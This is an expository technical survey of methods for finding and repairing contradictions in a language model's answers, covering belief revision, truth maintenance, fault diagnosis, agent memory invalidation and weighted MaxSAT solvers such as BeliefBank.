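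Giving new information priority makes sense when it is more trustworthy than the old beliefs, as when a friend who knows the book explains that it is a novel. Even then, changing as little as possible may not lead to the truth. Aravanis cites work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets on "universal" revision methods, which can find the truth whenever any learning method could. Under suitable assumptions, two other ways of revising are universal, but minimal revision in general is not.

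AGM also has trouble when the beliefs contradict each other from the start. It requires a set of beliefs to contain all its consequences, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the only contradictory set is the one that contains everything. Macaw's mistake about sparrows would be indistinguishable from a mistake about chess. The usual remedy is a *belief base*, which lists statements held in their own right, such as a model's recorded answers, and need not include everything they imply.

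*Consolidation* makes a contradictory belief base consistent by removing its more dispensable members. Under minimal change, Macaw's three answers can be made consistent by withdrawing any one of them, and the choice again depends on which answer someone has ranked lowest.

A base can also record which beliefs depend on which. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, but Bob expects her vote because he believes she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. A list of a model's verdicts doesn't show these dependencies, which is why truth maintenance systems also store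 the reasons for each belief.

### Theories in which new information can lose

*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) reviews theories that drop Success. The simplest for our purposes is *semi-revision*, which adds the new statement to the base even if this creates a contradiction, and then consolidates the base. The new statement survives only if it has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs it contradicts. In the sparrow case, this means that none of the three answers gets priority because of the order they came in.

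Other versions of the theory decide how much of the new statement to accept before changing any beliefs. *Screened revision* protects some core beliefs and rejects any statement that contradicts them. *Credibility-limited revision* accepts a statement only if it is in a set marked as credible. *Selective revision* can accept part of a statement. Given "the bird outside is a sparrow with no feet", it might accept that the bird is a sparrow but not that it has no feet. All three remove the bias toward the latest answer, but someone still has to specify which beliefs are core, which statements are credible or which part to accept.

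*Belief merging* starts from several sources instead of one set of beliefs and one newcomer. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, concentrate on sources of equal reliability. One common method measures how far each possible case is from what each source claims, and picks the case with the smallest total distance. Distance here is the number of basic facts that would have to change to make the claim true. Treating Macaw's three answers as three sources gives:

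| Possible case | "Is a bird" | "If a bird, then feet" | "No feet" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with feet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird without feet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not a bird, with feet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Not a bird, without feet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three cases tie, as they should under equal treatment. Konieczny and Pino Pérez make fairness a postulate. When an operator merges two sources that each respect the fixed constraints, the result must be compatible with both or neither. A fair merge of the answers "a sparrow has feet" and "a sparrow has no feet" accepts neither.

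Further answers can break the tie. If Macaw also gave the answer "a sparrow has feet" to two other wordings of the question, the total for a bird with feet would stay at 1 and the other totals would be 2 or 3. Adding up distances is a *majority* method, because a claim that is repeated often enough prevails even if it is wrong, as can happen in any vote among a model's own answers.

*Arbitration* methods try instead to leave no source too dissatisfied. Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference with four co-owners of a block of flats considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more would raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the increase, one wants nothing built and no increase, and one wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase. Minimizing the total distance from the owners' wishes means building all three and raising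 the rent. Comparing the options by their most dissatisfied owner first means building only the tennis court or only the car park, with no increase. None of the owners asked for either outcome, but both are reasonable compromises between neighbours. On a question of fact, there is no reason to expect such a compromise to be true.

Equal weights are open to a similar objection. They are a sensible default for combining people's preferences, but Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues that not knowing which source is more reliable is different from knowing that they are equally reliable. In his example, two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are, from 0 to 3. The first rates A at 3, B at 1 and C at 0, and the second rates A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3. With equal weights, B wins with the lowest total, 2, against 3 for each of the others. If we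 learn that the first source is twice as reliable, the totals become 6, 3 and 3, so B and C tie. A fact that holds in B but not in C is therefore accepted when we know nothing about the sources' reliability, but becomes uncertain when we learn more.

Liberatore's solution is to consider every possible weighting and accept only what holds under all of them. This rule is almost useless for Macaw's answers. Depending on the weights, the best case can be a bird with feet, a bird without feet, or something that is neither a bird nor has feet. None of the three answers holds in all of these cases, so the rule withdraws all three, including the two that are correct. I think this is the right result if we know nothing about how reliable the answers are.

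### Correcting an error or recording a change

Everything so far assumes that the world has stayed the same and only the information about it has changed. The logic is different when the world has changed, a case Katsuno and Mendelzon called *update*. Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on it, you can conclude that there is no magazine. But if they tell you that a book has just been put there, you can't conclude that, because the magazine may already have been there.

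Katsuno and Mendelzon's approach attaches a time to each statement, which can resolve an apparent contradiction in a model's answers. "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" was true in 2015 and false in 2021, and a model trained on text from both years may answer either way. With dates attached, both answers can be correct and neither needs to go. Without them, a repair procedure would look for an error and might reverse an answer that was right for the year the question was about. Whether sparrows have feet has not changed recently, so Macaw's answers about them call for revision.

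### Using confidence as entrenchment

A model's confidences may violate Dominance, so they can't always be used as an entrenchment ordering, where the model gives up its least confident answer first. "A sparrow has two feet" implies "a sparrow has feet", so Dominance requires the second statement to be at least as entrenched as the first. But a model that answers the two questions separately could have a confidence of 0.9 in "two feet" and only 0.7 in "feet". It would then have to give up "a sparrow has feet" while keeping "a sparrow has two feet", which is impossible because anyone who believes a sparrow has two feet is committed to believing it has feet.

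One could repair the numbers by raising 0.7 to 0.9 or by lowering 0.9 to 0.7. Suppose the model, when asked in different words, also answered with confidence 0.8 that a sparrow has no feet. Then "feet" has the higher confidence if we raise the lower number, but "no feet" does if we lower the higher one. Deciding which confidence to correct is therefore the same problem as deciding which answer is wrong.

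Genuine probabilities always satisfy Dominance, because a statement can't be more probable than something it implies, but they generally violate Conjunctiveness. If two independent answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are right is 0.72, which is lower than either. An entrenchment ordering would rank the conjunction equal to the weaker answer. So even a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities would not give an entrenchment ordering.

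The same problem arises when a cutoff is used to turn probabilities into plain beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two statements each have a probability of 0.96, and their conjunction has a probability of 0.94. With a cutoff of 0.95, one would believe each statement but not their conjunction.

Ranking answers individually also fails to combine the evidence from several answers. Suppose a model answers "a sparrow has no feet" with confidence 0.95, and answers with confidence 0.8 each that a sparrow hops on its feet, perches on its feet and has claws on its feet. Each of these three answers contradicts the first, so a rule that drops the less confident belief in each conflict would drop all three. But suppose each confidence is the probability that the answer is right, and errors are independent. "No feet" can be right only if the other three answers are all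 wrong, and the probability of that combination is 0.95 × 0.2³, or 0.0076. The probability that "no feet" is wrong is 0.05. Given the contradictions, the most confident answer therefore has only a 0.0076 / (0.0076 + 0.05), or about 13%, chance of being right.

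## How do truth maintenance and fault diagnosis trace a contradiction to its source?

Truth maintenance and fault diagnosis can narrow a contradiction to a few possible sources, but neither can identify the wrong one without further information. A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each belief and follows them back from the contradiction. Fault diagnosis began as a way to find broken parts in machines. It needs only the minimal conflicts, not stored reasons, so it suits a model's answers better. A minimal conflict is a set of answers that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed.

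### Following the reasons back

*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records, with each belief, the other beliefs that support it. This record is called a *justification*, and the beliefs that the program did not derive from others are its *assumptions*. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979.

Suppose the program assumes that a sparrow is a bird, that every bird has feet and that a sparrow has no feet. It derives from the first two that a sparrow has feet, and from this that a sparrow can perch on a wire. It now holds both that a sparrow has feet and that it has none, and it deals with the contradiction in four steps:

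1. It looks up the justifications of the two clashing beliefs. "A sparrow has feet" rests on "a sparrow is a bird" and "every bird has feet". "A sparrow has no feet" is an assumption and rests on nothing else.
2. It lists the assumptions it has reached. These three are the suspects.
3. It withdraws one of them, say "a sparrow is a bird".
4. It withdraws whatever has lost its support. "A sparrow has feet" goes, and then "a sparrow can perch on a wire".

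Doyle called this *dependency-directed backtracking*. Traditional programs undid their most recent choice first, even if it had nothing to do with the contradiction. Doyle's program goes directly to the assumptions behind the contradiction, however old they are.

A belief can have more than one justification. If the program had also assumed that a sparrow hops on its feet, "a sparrow has feet" would remain after step 4, and the program would have to trace the contradiction again. Justifications can also be circular. If "a sparrow has feet" and "a sparrow can perch" were each justified only by the other, both would remain even after the program had removed everything else. The program therefore keeps a belief only if its support leads back to something outside the circle.

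Doyle also let a justification require the absence of another belief. "A penguin can fly" might rest on the presence of "a penguin is a bird" and the absence of "penguins are an exception". Once given the fact that penguins cannot fly, the program can add the exception and keep "a penguin is a bird". This is the correct repair, and ranking general rules above particular facts did not produce it. But it works only because whoever wrote the justification foresaw that some birds might be exceptions.

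Doyle later used the name "reason maintenance", which is better because the records contain reasons for beliefs but no evidence that the beliefs are true. In the sparrow example, the records give no grounds for choosing among the three suspects. They help even less with Macaw's original answers. Macaw answered each question separately, so every answer is an assumption, and tracing the contradiction leads back to the same three answers.

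### Recording every set of assumptions that fails

Doyle's program holds one set of beliefs at a time, so it has to withdraw a suspect assumption to see what would follow without it. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published an assumption-based version that holds several sets of beliefs at once. For each derived statement, it stores the smallest sets of assumptions from which the statement follows.

Take four answers, and give each a letter:

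- A: "A sparrow has no feet."
- B: "A sparrow is a bird."
- C: "Every bird has feet."
- D: "A sparrow hops on its feet."

"A sparrow has feet" follows from {B, C} and also from {D}. Adding A to either set produces a contradiction, so the system records {A, B, C} and {A, D} as sets whose members cannot all be true. De Kleer called such sets *nogoods*, and those that contain no smaller nogood are the minimal conflicts.

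From then on, the system skips any combination that contains a nogood. The two nogoods here rule out five of the sixteen possible combinations of the four answers. Of the eleven that remain, three would become contradictory if any other answer were added: {B, C, D}, {A, B} and {A, C}. Keeping one of these means rejecting {A}, {C, D} or {B, D}, respectively. The drawback of this completeness is that the number of combinations doubles with each added assumption, so thirty answers have more than a billion.

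### Diagnosing a faulty circuit

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) addresses the same problem for machines. The task is to find which parts could be faulty when an observation conflicts with the description of how the machine should work.

His example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the total is two, or 10 in binary, so the circuit should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1. Instead, it outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0. The sum digit would be right if gates A and D both worked, and the carry digit would be right if gates A, B and C all worked. The fifth gate could not have caused either error. The minimal conflicts are therefore {A, D} and {A, B, C}, the same as for the four answers about sparrows.

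A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. A diagnosis is a set of parts whose failure would explain the observation, and it is minimal if no part can be left out. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) restates Reiter's result as one of the two important links between diagnoses and conflicts. When the parts are beliefs, a minimal diagnosis is a set of beliefs to withdraw, none of which could have been kept if the rest were withdrawn. Minimal diagnoses can differ in size. For example, {B, D} is minimal because neither B nor D is enough alone, although {A} is smaller.

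Reiter's procedure finds these repairs by building a tree:

1. Start with one conflict, say {A, B, C}, and make a branch for each member.
2. On branch A, withdraw A. The remaining answers B, C and D are consistent, so {A} is a repair.
3. On branch B, withdraw B. A and D still conflict, so this branch divides in two. Withdrawing D gives the repair {B, D}. Withdrawing A would give {A, B}, which contains the repair {A} and is therefore wasteful, so the procedure drops it.
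4. Branch C works the same way and gives {C, D}.

Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the procedure, as Reiter described it, can miss some diagnoses when the conflicts fed into the tree are not minimal, and they published a corrected version. An unreliable checker can supply such conflicts.

### The smallest repair may not be the most probable

{A} is the smallest of the three repairs, but choosing it only makes sense if all the answers are about equally likely to be wrong. De Kleer and Williams, in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), ranked diagnoses by probability instead. Let $p_i$ be the probability that answer $i$ is wrong, before anyone looks for contradictions, and suppose that errors are independent. The probability that the answers in a set $W$ are wrong and all the others are right is then

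$$P(W) = \prod_{i}(1-p_i)\;\prod_{i \in W}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The first product is the probability that every answer is right, which is the same for every repair. Repairs therefore differ only in the second product, the product of the error odds. (The logarithms of these odds add up, which makes them convenient as weights for a solver.)

With error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for A, B, C and D, the results are:

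| Repair | Product of error odds | Chance that exactly these answers are wrong, given the conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.11 | 14% |
| {B, D} | 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.11 | 13% |
| {C, D} | 0.67 × 0.43 = 0.29 | 36% |

The most probable repair withdraws two answers, although withdrawing one would be enough. In the remaining 37% of cases, at least one of these repairs withdraws only wrong answers but leaves at least one other wrong answer in place.

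The two conflicts also change the probability that each individual answer is wrong. It is now 71% for D, 62% for C, 42% for A and 31% for B. D started out as more reliable than C but is now more likely to be wrong because it belongs to the conflict with only two members. If A is right, D must be wrong.

For the circuit, engineers can estimate the error probabilities by counting how often gates of each kind fail. For the sparrow, the probabilities would have to come from the model's confidence, which is misleading here because the model is 90% confident in its one false answer, "a sparrow has no feet" (A). The most probable repair therefore keeps A and withdraws two true answers, while the smallest repair, {A}, happens to be correct. If A's error probability were 0.4 instead of 0.1, its odds of being wrong would rise to 0.67, and {A} would be both the smallest and the most probable repair.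 An entrenchment ordering depends on its ranking in the same way, but it compares individual beliefs rather than whole repairs.

### Choosing the next question

A diagnosis often ends with several plausible candidates, and then someone has to take another measurement. De Kleer and Williams chose the one expected to leave the least uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

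where $q_k$ is the current probability of candidate $k$. Entropy is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. If every candidate predicts a definite result, the best measurement is the one whose result is hardest to predict.

In the sparrow example, if we ignore the cases with extra errors, the three repairs {A}, {B, D} and {C, D} have probabilities of 22%, 21% and 57%, and the entropy is 1.42 bits. If someone can look up one of the four answers in an encyclopedia, looking up C, "every bird has feet", leaves 0.43 bits on average, because C is wrong in 57% of cases and right in 43%. Looking up any of the others leaves about 0.66 bits.

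Checking the encyclopedia confirms that every bird has feet, which eliminates {C, D}. The two remaining repairs are about equally likely, and looking up any of the other three answers decides between them. So two checks find the wrong answer, even though the model's confidences favored the wrong repair.

Asking the model is much less informative than looking up the answer. If the model answers the question about C correctly 80% of the time, whichever repair is right, its answer provides only 0.27 bits of information instead of 0.99. If it would just repeat its earlier answer, asking again provides no information. A new question such as "Does a sparrow leave footprints in snow?" may be more useful, since the model might answer it from different knowledge.

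### Finding conflicts in ordinary sentences

Reiter's theory assumes a formal description that a program can check for consistency. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use a language model as the checker instead. Their method, QXR, gives the model a list of claims and asks whether they are consistent. If the model answers that they are not, QXR does the following:

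1. It searches for a minimal conflict with QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004 that repeatedly splits the list in half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If each half is consistent but the whole is not, the conflict must include claims from both. The algorithm then keeps one half fixed while it shrinks the other, and afterwards does the reverse.
2. It deletes a small set of claims that hits every conflict it has found.
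3. It asks the model about the remaining claims, and repeats the process until the model judges them consistent.

The number of questions needed for each conflict grows with the size of the conflict and only with the logarithm of the number of claims. Comparing every pair among 30 claims takes 435 questions and would still miss conflicts like the one among Macaw's three answers, no two of which contradict each other.

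He and colleagues built tests from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. They planted contradictions in lists of about 30 claims. A further test, RAMDocs, uses conflicting passages that a search system might retrieve for one question. The comparison method, direct prompting, asks the model once for the largest consistent subset. F1 here measures how well the claims that a method keeps match a reference set:

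| Test | Models | F1, direct prompting | F1, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 7 | 0.61–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 |
| FEVER | 7 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| RAMDocs | 5 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.82–0.92 |

Direct prompting usually failed by deleting too much. With direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept on VitaminC, against 97% with QXR. But the same model did better with direct prompting on FEVER (0.99 against 0.96), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with it on RAMDocs.

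A VitaminC list has 28 claims on average, and about four deletions make it consistent, so the baseline F1 for a method that deletes nothing is roughly 0.92. On FEVER it is about 0.94. QXR beats both baselines, but direct prompting falls below the VitaminC baseline for most of the models. Each VitaminC conflict involves only two claims, so this test does not show how well the method handles conflicts among three or more.

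He and colleagues count any smallest repair as correct, which is a more serious limitation for assigning blame. Each planted conflict on VitaminC is a pair of contradictory claims, and deleting either one earns full marks. Deleting one claim at random from each of four such pairs could therefore earn a perfect score and still leave two false claims on average.

QXR's choice of which answer to delete has little to do with which one is wrong. In these experiments, it finds one conflict per round, and deleting any member of that conflict removes it, so a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one to delete. QXR can also delete more answers than necessary. With the four sparrow answers, it might find {A, D} first and delete D, then find {A, B, C} and delete A, although deleting A alone would have removed both conflicts. He and colleagues suggest giving less reliable claims a lower deletion cost,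 which would introduce something like the error odds above, but they did not test this.

The judge can also be wrong. If it labels an inconsistent list consistent, QXR stops too early and leaves a contradiction in place. If it labels a consistent list inconsistent, QXR searches for a conflict that does not exist and deletes a sound claim. An error during the halving can lead the search to claims that are not part of the conflict.

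He and colleagues prove that the final list is consistent if the judge makes no errors. With an unreliable judge, they can guarantee only that the list no longer contains any of the conflicts QXR found, whether or not those conflicts were real. They asked each question only once and did not vary the judge's error rate in any experiment. Finding a two-claim conflict among 30 claims takes on the order of ten judgments. If each judgment is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right only about 82% of the time.

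### Withdrawing what depended on a mistake

Some systems from 2026 use recorded reasons to find which other beliefs must be dropped once one has failed. They are for *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools, often over many sessions, and keep notes in between. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such notes can mislead an agent even though each was true when written. For example, an agent checks a software library and notes that it passed. The library depends on another component, which relies on a digital signing key. Weeks later, the user mentions in passing that the key is no longer valid. The note still records a pass and contains no reference to the key.

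The Tether system works much like Doyle's. When the agent records a check, a language model also records which items the result depends on. Before the agent reads its notes, a program follows these links through the whole store and marks a result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version. Some results are withdrawn needlessly because of newer versions. The mark signals that the agent should run the check again.

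In simulated histories with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, users asked the agent to publish 1,364 items that had become invalid because something they depended on had failed. With ordinary notes, the agent published 844 of them. With Tether, it published 4 and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Marking every earlier result as unsettled after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

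Tether has an easier task than someone judging a model's contradictory answers, because it doesn't have to work out which of several items is wrong. The user's message identifies the item that failed, and a verification tool gives the right answer about everything else.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives notes more than two possible states. When new evidence replaces a note, PACMI marks that note as superseded and marks the notes that depended on it as either needing verification or useful only for questions about the past. On 300 test questions, PACMI made 3 errors, and the best alternative made 29. But tracing dependent notes may have contributed little. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Most of the benefit came from a separate step that checks whether a question takes an outdated fact for granted. On the 100 questions of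 that kind, removing this step raised errors from 3 to 50. Each test case had only six earlier notes, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. Tracing might help more with a larger store.

### Missing reasons

PACMI's test came with the dependencies already marked, and in Tether's main test users stated them in the same message that asked for the check. When users stated them in a different session, Tether recorded fewer of the links. The share of invalid items that the agent published rose from 0.6% to 9.4% when that session came before the check, and to 22.1% when it came after. Across these tests, the agent published 1 of the 370 invalid items with a complete chain of links, but 40 of the 81 with a missing link.

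Answers like Macaw's come with no links to the reasons they depend on. A model can generate reasons when prompted, but its answer may not have depended on them. If it didn't, withdrawing a false reason may leave a wrong answer in place or remove a correct one. Fault diagnosis avoids this problem because it needs only the conflicts, but any answer in a minimal conflict could still be wrong.

Models often miss dependencies that nobody has stated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases in which something a user mentions makes an earlier statement out of date without contradicting it directly. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions having broken a leg. When asked directly whether the old statement still held, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested but no longer Google's newest, identified the change in 92% of cases where both statements concerned the same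 fact, such as where the user lives. It identified 69% of changes that followed only through a dependency, as with the leg and the cycling. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 35% and 9%.

Looking for dependencies as soon as new information arrives seems to help. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this and marks the affected notes as stale before anyone asks a question. Across all question types in their test, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

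## How can a solver choose which answers to reverse?

A solver can assign a penalty to reversing each answer and to breaking each rule, then search for the set of verdicts with the smallest total penalty. Fault diagnosis finds the conflicts first and then looks for repairs, but this kind of solver considers all the answers and rules together. It may leave a contradiction in place if breaking a rule carries a smaller penalty than reversing an answer. Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank on this idea in 2021.

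### Turning answers and rules into clauses

BeliefBank is a memory attached to Macaw, whose own parameters never change. For each answer, it stores the sentence, the verdict and Macaw's confidence. A separate list holds the rules and their weights. Questions arrive in batches, and after each batch the program revises the memory:

1. It turns every stored answer into a *clause*. A clause consists of one or more statements, or negations of statements, joined by "or". An answer gives the simplest kind, such as "a poodle is a dog", with a penalty of 0.9 for reversing it.
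2. It turns every rule into a clause as well. "If a poodle is a dog, it has a tail" becomes "a poodle is not a dog, or it has a tail", which is false only for a dog without a tail.
3. It multiplies all the confidences by one factor, which sets how much the answers count against the rules.
4. It passes the clauses to Z3, a general-purpose solver, which finds the verdicts that violate the smallest total weight of clauses. This is the weighted MaxSAT problem.
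5. It overwrites any stored verdict that the solver has changed.

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes a variant of maximum satisfiability with two kinds of clause. Every solution must satisfy the *hard* clauses, and only the *soft* ones have weights. In BeliefBank all the clauses are soft, so the solver can break any rule if the answers that conflict with it have enough weight.

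Macaw answered that a pine is a plant, that it is a tree and that it is a vertebrate. With made-up weights, and with a factor of 1 in step 3, the clauses might be:

| Weight | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | plant | Macaw's answer |
| 0.9 | vertebrate | Macaw's answer |
| 0.9 | tree | Macaw's answer |
| 1.0 | not a plant, or not a vertebrate | no plant is a vertebrate |
| 1.0 | not a vertebrate, or not a plant | no vertebrate is a plant |
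| 1.0 | not a tree, or a plant | every tree is a plant |

The fourth and fifth clauses are the same apart from their order, because BeliefBank writes each mutual exclusion as two rules. Accepting both "plant" and "vertebrate" therefore costs 2.0. The four cheapest ways to deal with Macaw's answers, apart from a tie for third place, are:

| Answers reversed | Penalty for reversals | Penalty for broken rules | Total |
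|---|---|---|---|
| vertebrate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| plant and tree | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| plant | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| none | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The solver correctly reverses "vertebrate", although Macaw assigns it higher confidence than "plant". The answer about trees keeps the solver from reversing "plant" instead. Without that answer, reversing "plant" would add a penalty of only 0.8, and the solver would label a pine a vertebrate. Kassner and colleagues report that in the real case, reversing "plant" would also have broken many other rules.

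Wrong answers can support each other in the same way. Suppose Macaw also answered with confidence 0.9 that a pine is a fish, and the list contained the rule that every fish is a vertebrate. The way to give up "vertebrate" with the smallest penalty would then be to give up "fish" as well, for a total penalty of 1.8. Giving up "plant" and "tree" would still carry a penalty of only 1.7, so the solver would reverse those two correct answers and keep the wrong ones. The method relies on true answers having more support from related answers than false ones.

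### Raw confidence and log-odds

The penalties matter as much as the rules. Suppose a model answers with confidence 0.99 that a whale is a mammal, and with confidence 0.6 each that a whale is a fish and that a whale has gills. No mammal is a fish or has gills, so the first answer conflicts with both of the others.

If the penalties are the raw confidences, reversing "mammal" costs 0.99 and reversing the other two answers costs 1.2. The solver reverses "mammal", the only correct answer. The alternative is to use the log-odds of each confidence $p$ as its penalty:

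$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The penalty for reversing "mammal" is now 4.6, and the penalty for reversing the other two answers is 0.4 each, or 0.8 together. So the solver keeps "mammal" and reverses the two wrong answers.

The difference arises because raw confidences penalize reversing a certain answer too little. On a yes/no question, a model that picks the likelier option has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the penalty for reversing a certain answer is at most twice the penalty for reversing a pure guess, and a solver would reverse one certain answer before it reversed three guesses. With log-odds, reversing a pure guess carries no penalty, and the penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. BeliefBank uses raw confidences, and its scaling factor doesn't fix this, because multiplying 0.99 and 1.2 by the same number never changes which is smaller.

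A solver that uses log-odds as penalties can reverse the most confident answer. In the earlier example, "a sparrow has no feet", with confidence 0.95, conflicted with three answers of confidence 0.8. The penalty is 2.9 for reversing the first answer and 4.2 for reversing the other three, so the solver correctly reverses the first.

### When the cheapest repair is the most probable

Under the right conditions, minimizing log-odds penalties finds the most probable set of verdicts. De Kleer and Williams ranked diagnoses by the product of their error odds, which are $(1-p)/p$ for an answer with confidence $p$. Taking logarithms turns the search for the largest product into a search for the smallest sum, where $W$ is a set of reversed answers that restores consistency:

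$$\max_W \prod_{i \in W}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_W \sum_{i \in W}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

*A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) gives the same translation into MaxSAT for classifiers, with the background knowledge as hard clauses and the log-odds as soft weights. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) credits a 2002 paper by Park with the reduction to MaxSAT.

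Voting theory gives the same weights. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that independent voters of known reliability are best combined by weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right, according to Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves a version of this result for combining several language models' answers to two-option questions. If all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a plain majority vote is best. Likewise, a solver with equal penalties and unbreakable rules looks for the smallest repair, as does He and colleagues' QXR.

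The result depends on three assumptions, and a language model's answers can violate all of them.

Each confidence has to equal the answer's real chance of being right. Suppose that answers given with confidence 0.99 are right only 65% of the time. The correct penalty for "a whale is a mammal" is then 0.62 instead of 4.6, which is less than the 0.81 for the other two answers together. Log-odds are more sensitive to such errors than raw confidences, because a small change in confidence near 1 changes the penalty a lot. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. Nitzan and Paroush's result assumes that the voters' reliability is known exactly, and Berend and Kontorovich point out that it doesn't cover the case where someone has to estimate that reliability.

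The errors also have to be independent. A model that mistakes a whale for a fish will probably also say that it has gills. Both answers come from one mistake, but the solver counts them as two pieces of evidence.

Finally, each rule must either have no exceptions or have a weight that reflects how often they occur. Suppose a model correctly answers that a penguin is a bird (confidence 0.95) and that it cannot fly (0.9). If the rule that birds fly has a weight of 0.8, the solver breaks the rule, because that carries the smallest penalty, and keeps both answers. If the weight is 1.0, the solver reverses "cannot fly". On the log-odds scale, breaking a rule with a weight of 3 makes a set of verdicts about 20 times less probable.

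Even when all three assumptions hold, the most probable set of verdicts can contain an answer that is probably wrong. If the confidences in the whale example drop to 0.6 for "mammal" and 0.55 for each of the other two answers, the penalty is 0.405 for reversing "mammal" and 0.401 for reversing both of the others, so the solver keeps "mammal". That combination is the most probable one, but its probability is only 23%. "Mammal" is wrong in every other consistent combination, so it has a 77% chance of being wrong.

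To find the probability of each answer separately, a program would have to add up the probabilities of all the consistent combinations. Ledaguenel and colleagues note that both this sum and the search for the best combination are intractable for general logical languages, meaning that no known method solves either in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### The experiment

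Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, using the T5-large version of Macaw. They collected 2,612 rules by hand from databases of everyday knowledge and word meanings. Of these, 1,836 were implications such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The other 776 expressed 388 mutual exclusions, on the assumption that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy of nouns never overlap.

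The experiment used only two rule weights, although each rule could have had its own. One weight applied to all the implications and exclusions, and the other to the backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...". Kassner and colleagues chose both weights by trying many combinations on 1,072 labelled facts about seven entities, so the method used some labelled data.

Because each rule concerns one entity at a time, the task splits into 85 separate problems, with an average of 147 statements each. A problem of that size still has far too many combinations of true and false to list, but MaxSAT solvers don't need to list them.

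The questions came in ten batches. The table gives F1 and consistency as percentages. "Feedback" means that the program added earlier answers to Macaw's prompt for a new question.

| Method | F1 after one batch | F1 after ten | Consistency after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw's raw answers | 69.2 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random answers about the same entity | 69.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, relevant answers | 69.2 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
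| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 72.4 | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver gained about 3 points of F1 after the first batch and 16.5 after the last. Its rules and their weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from having more related answers to compare. High consistency alone did not ensure a high F1, since the solver's answers were already 98.2% consistent after the first batch, when their F1 was only 72.3.

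The way Kassner and colleagues made the answer key probably inflates the solver's measured gain. People labelled only the statements that didn't follow from others under the rules, and the rest were inferred from the rules. The key therefore agrees with the same rules that the solver enforces. If a rule has an exception, the key may be wrong about it, and the solver would get credit for making the same mistake. Kassner and colleagues call these labels "silver" for this reason.

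In another experiment, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the memory after the first batch, six on average, and the solver then continued as before. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the effect of the corrections. Correcting one belief can change whether the solver reverses others that the rules connect to it.

### Which mistakes the rules can catch

Macaw's mistakes suited this method because nearly all were false "yes" answers. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) puts the share of true statements in this dataset at about 10%. At that share, Macaw's recall and precision imply roughly 1,000 false "yes" answers and about 25 false "no" answers.

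Implications alone catch few errors of this kind. A model that answers "yes" to everything satisfies every rule of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail", because it accepts every conclusion. It can only break exclusion rules. "A poodle is a plant" conflicts with "a poodle is a dog" only because the list includes a rule that nothing is both. Exclusion rules made up 30% of the list, but they probably exposed a large share of the errors caught in Macaw's answers.

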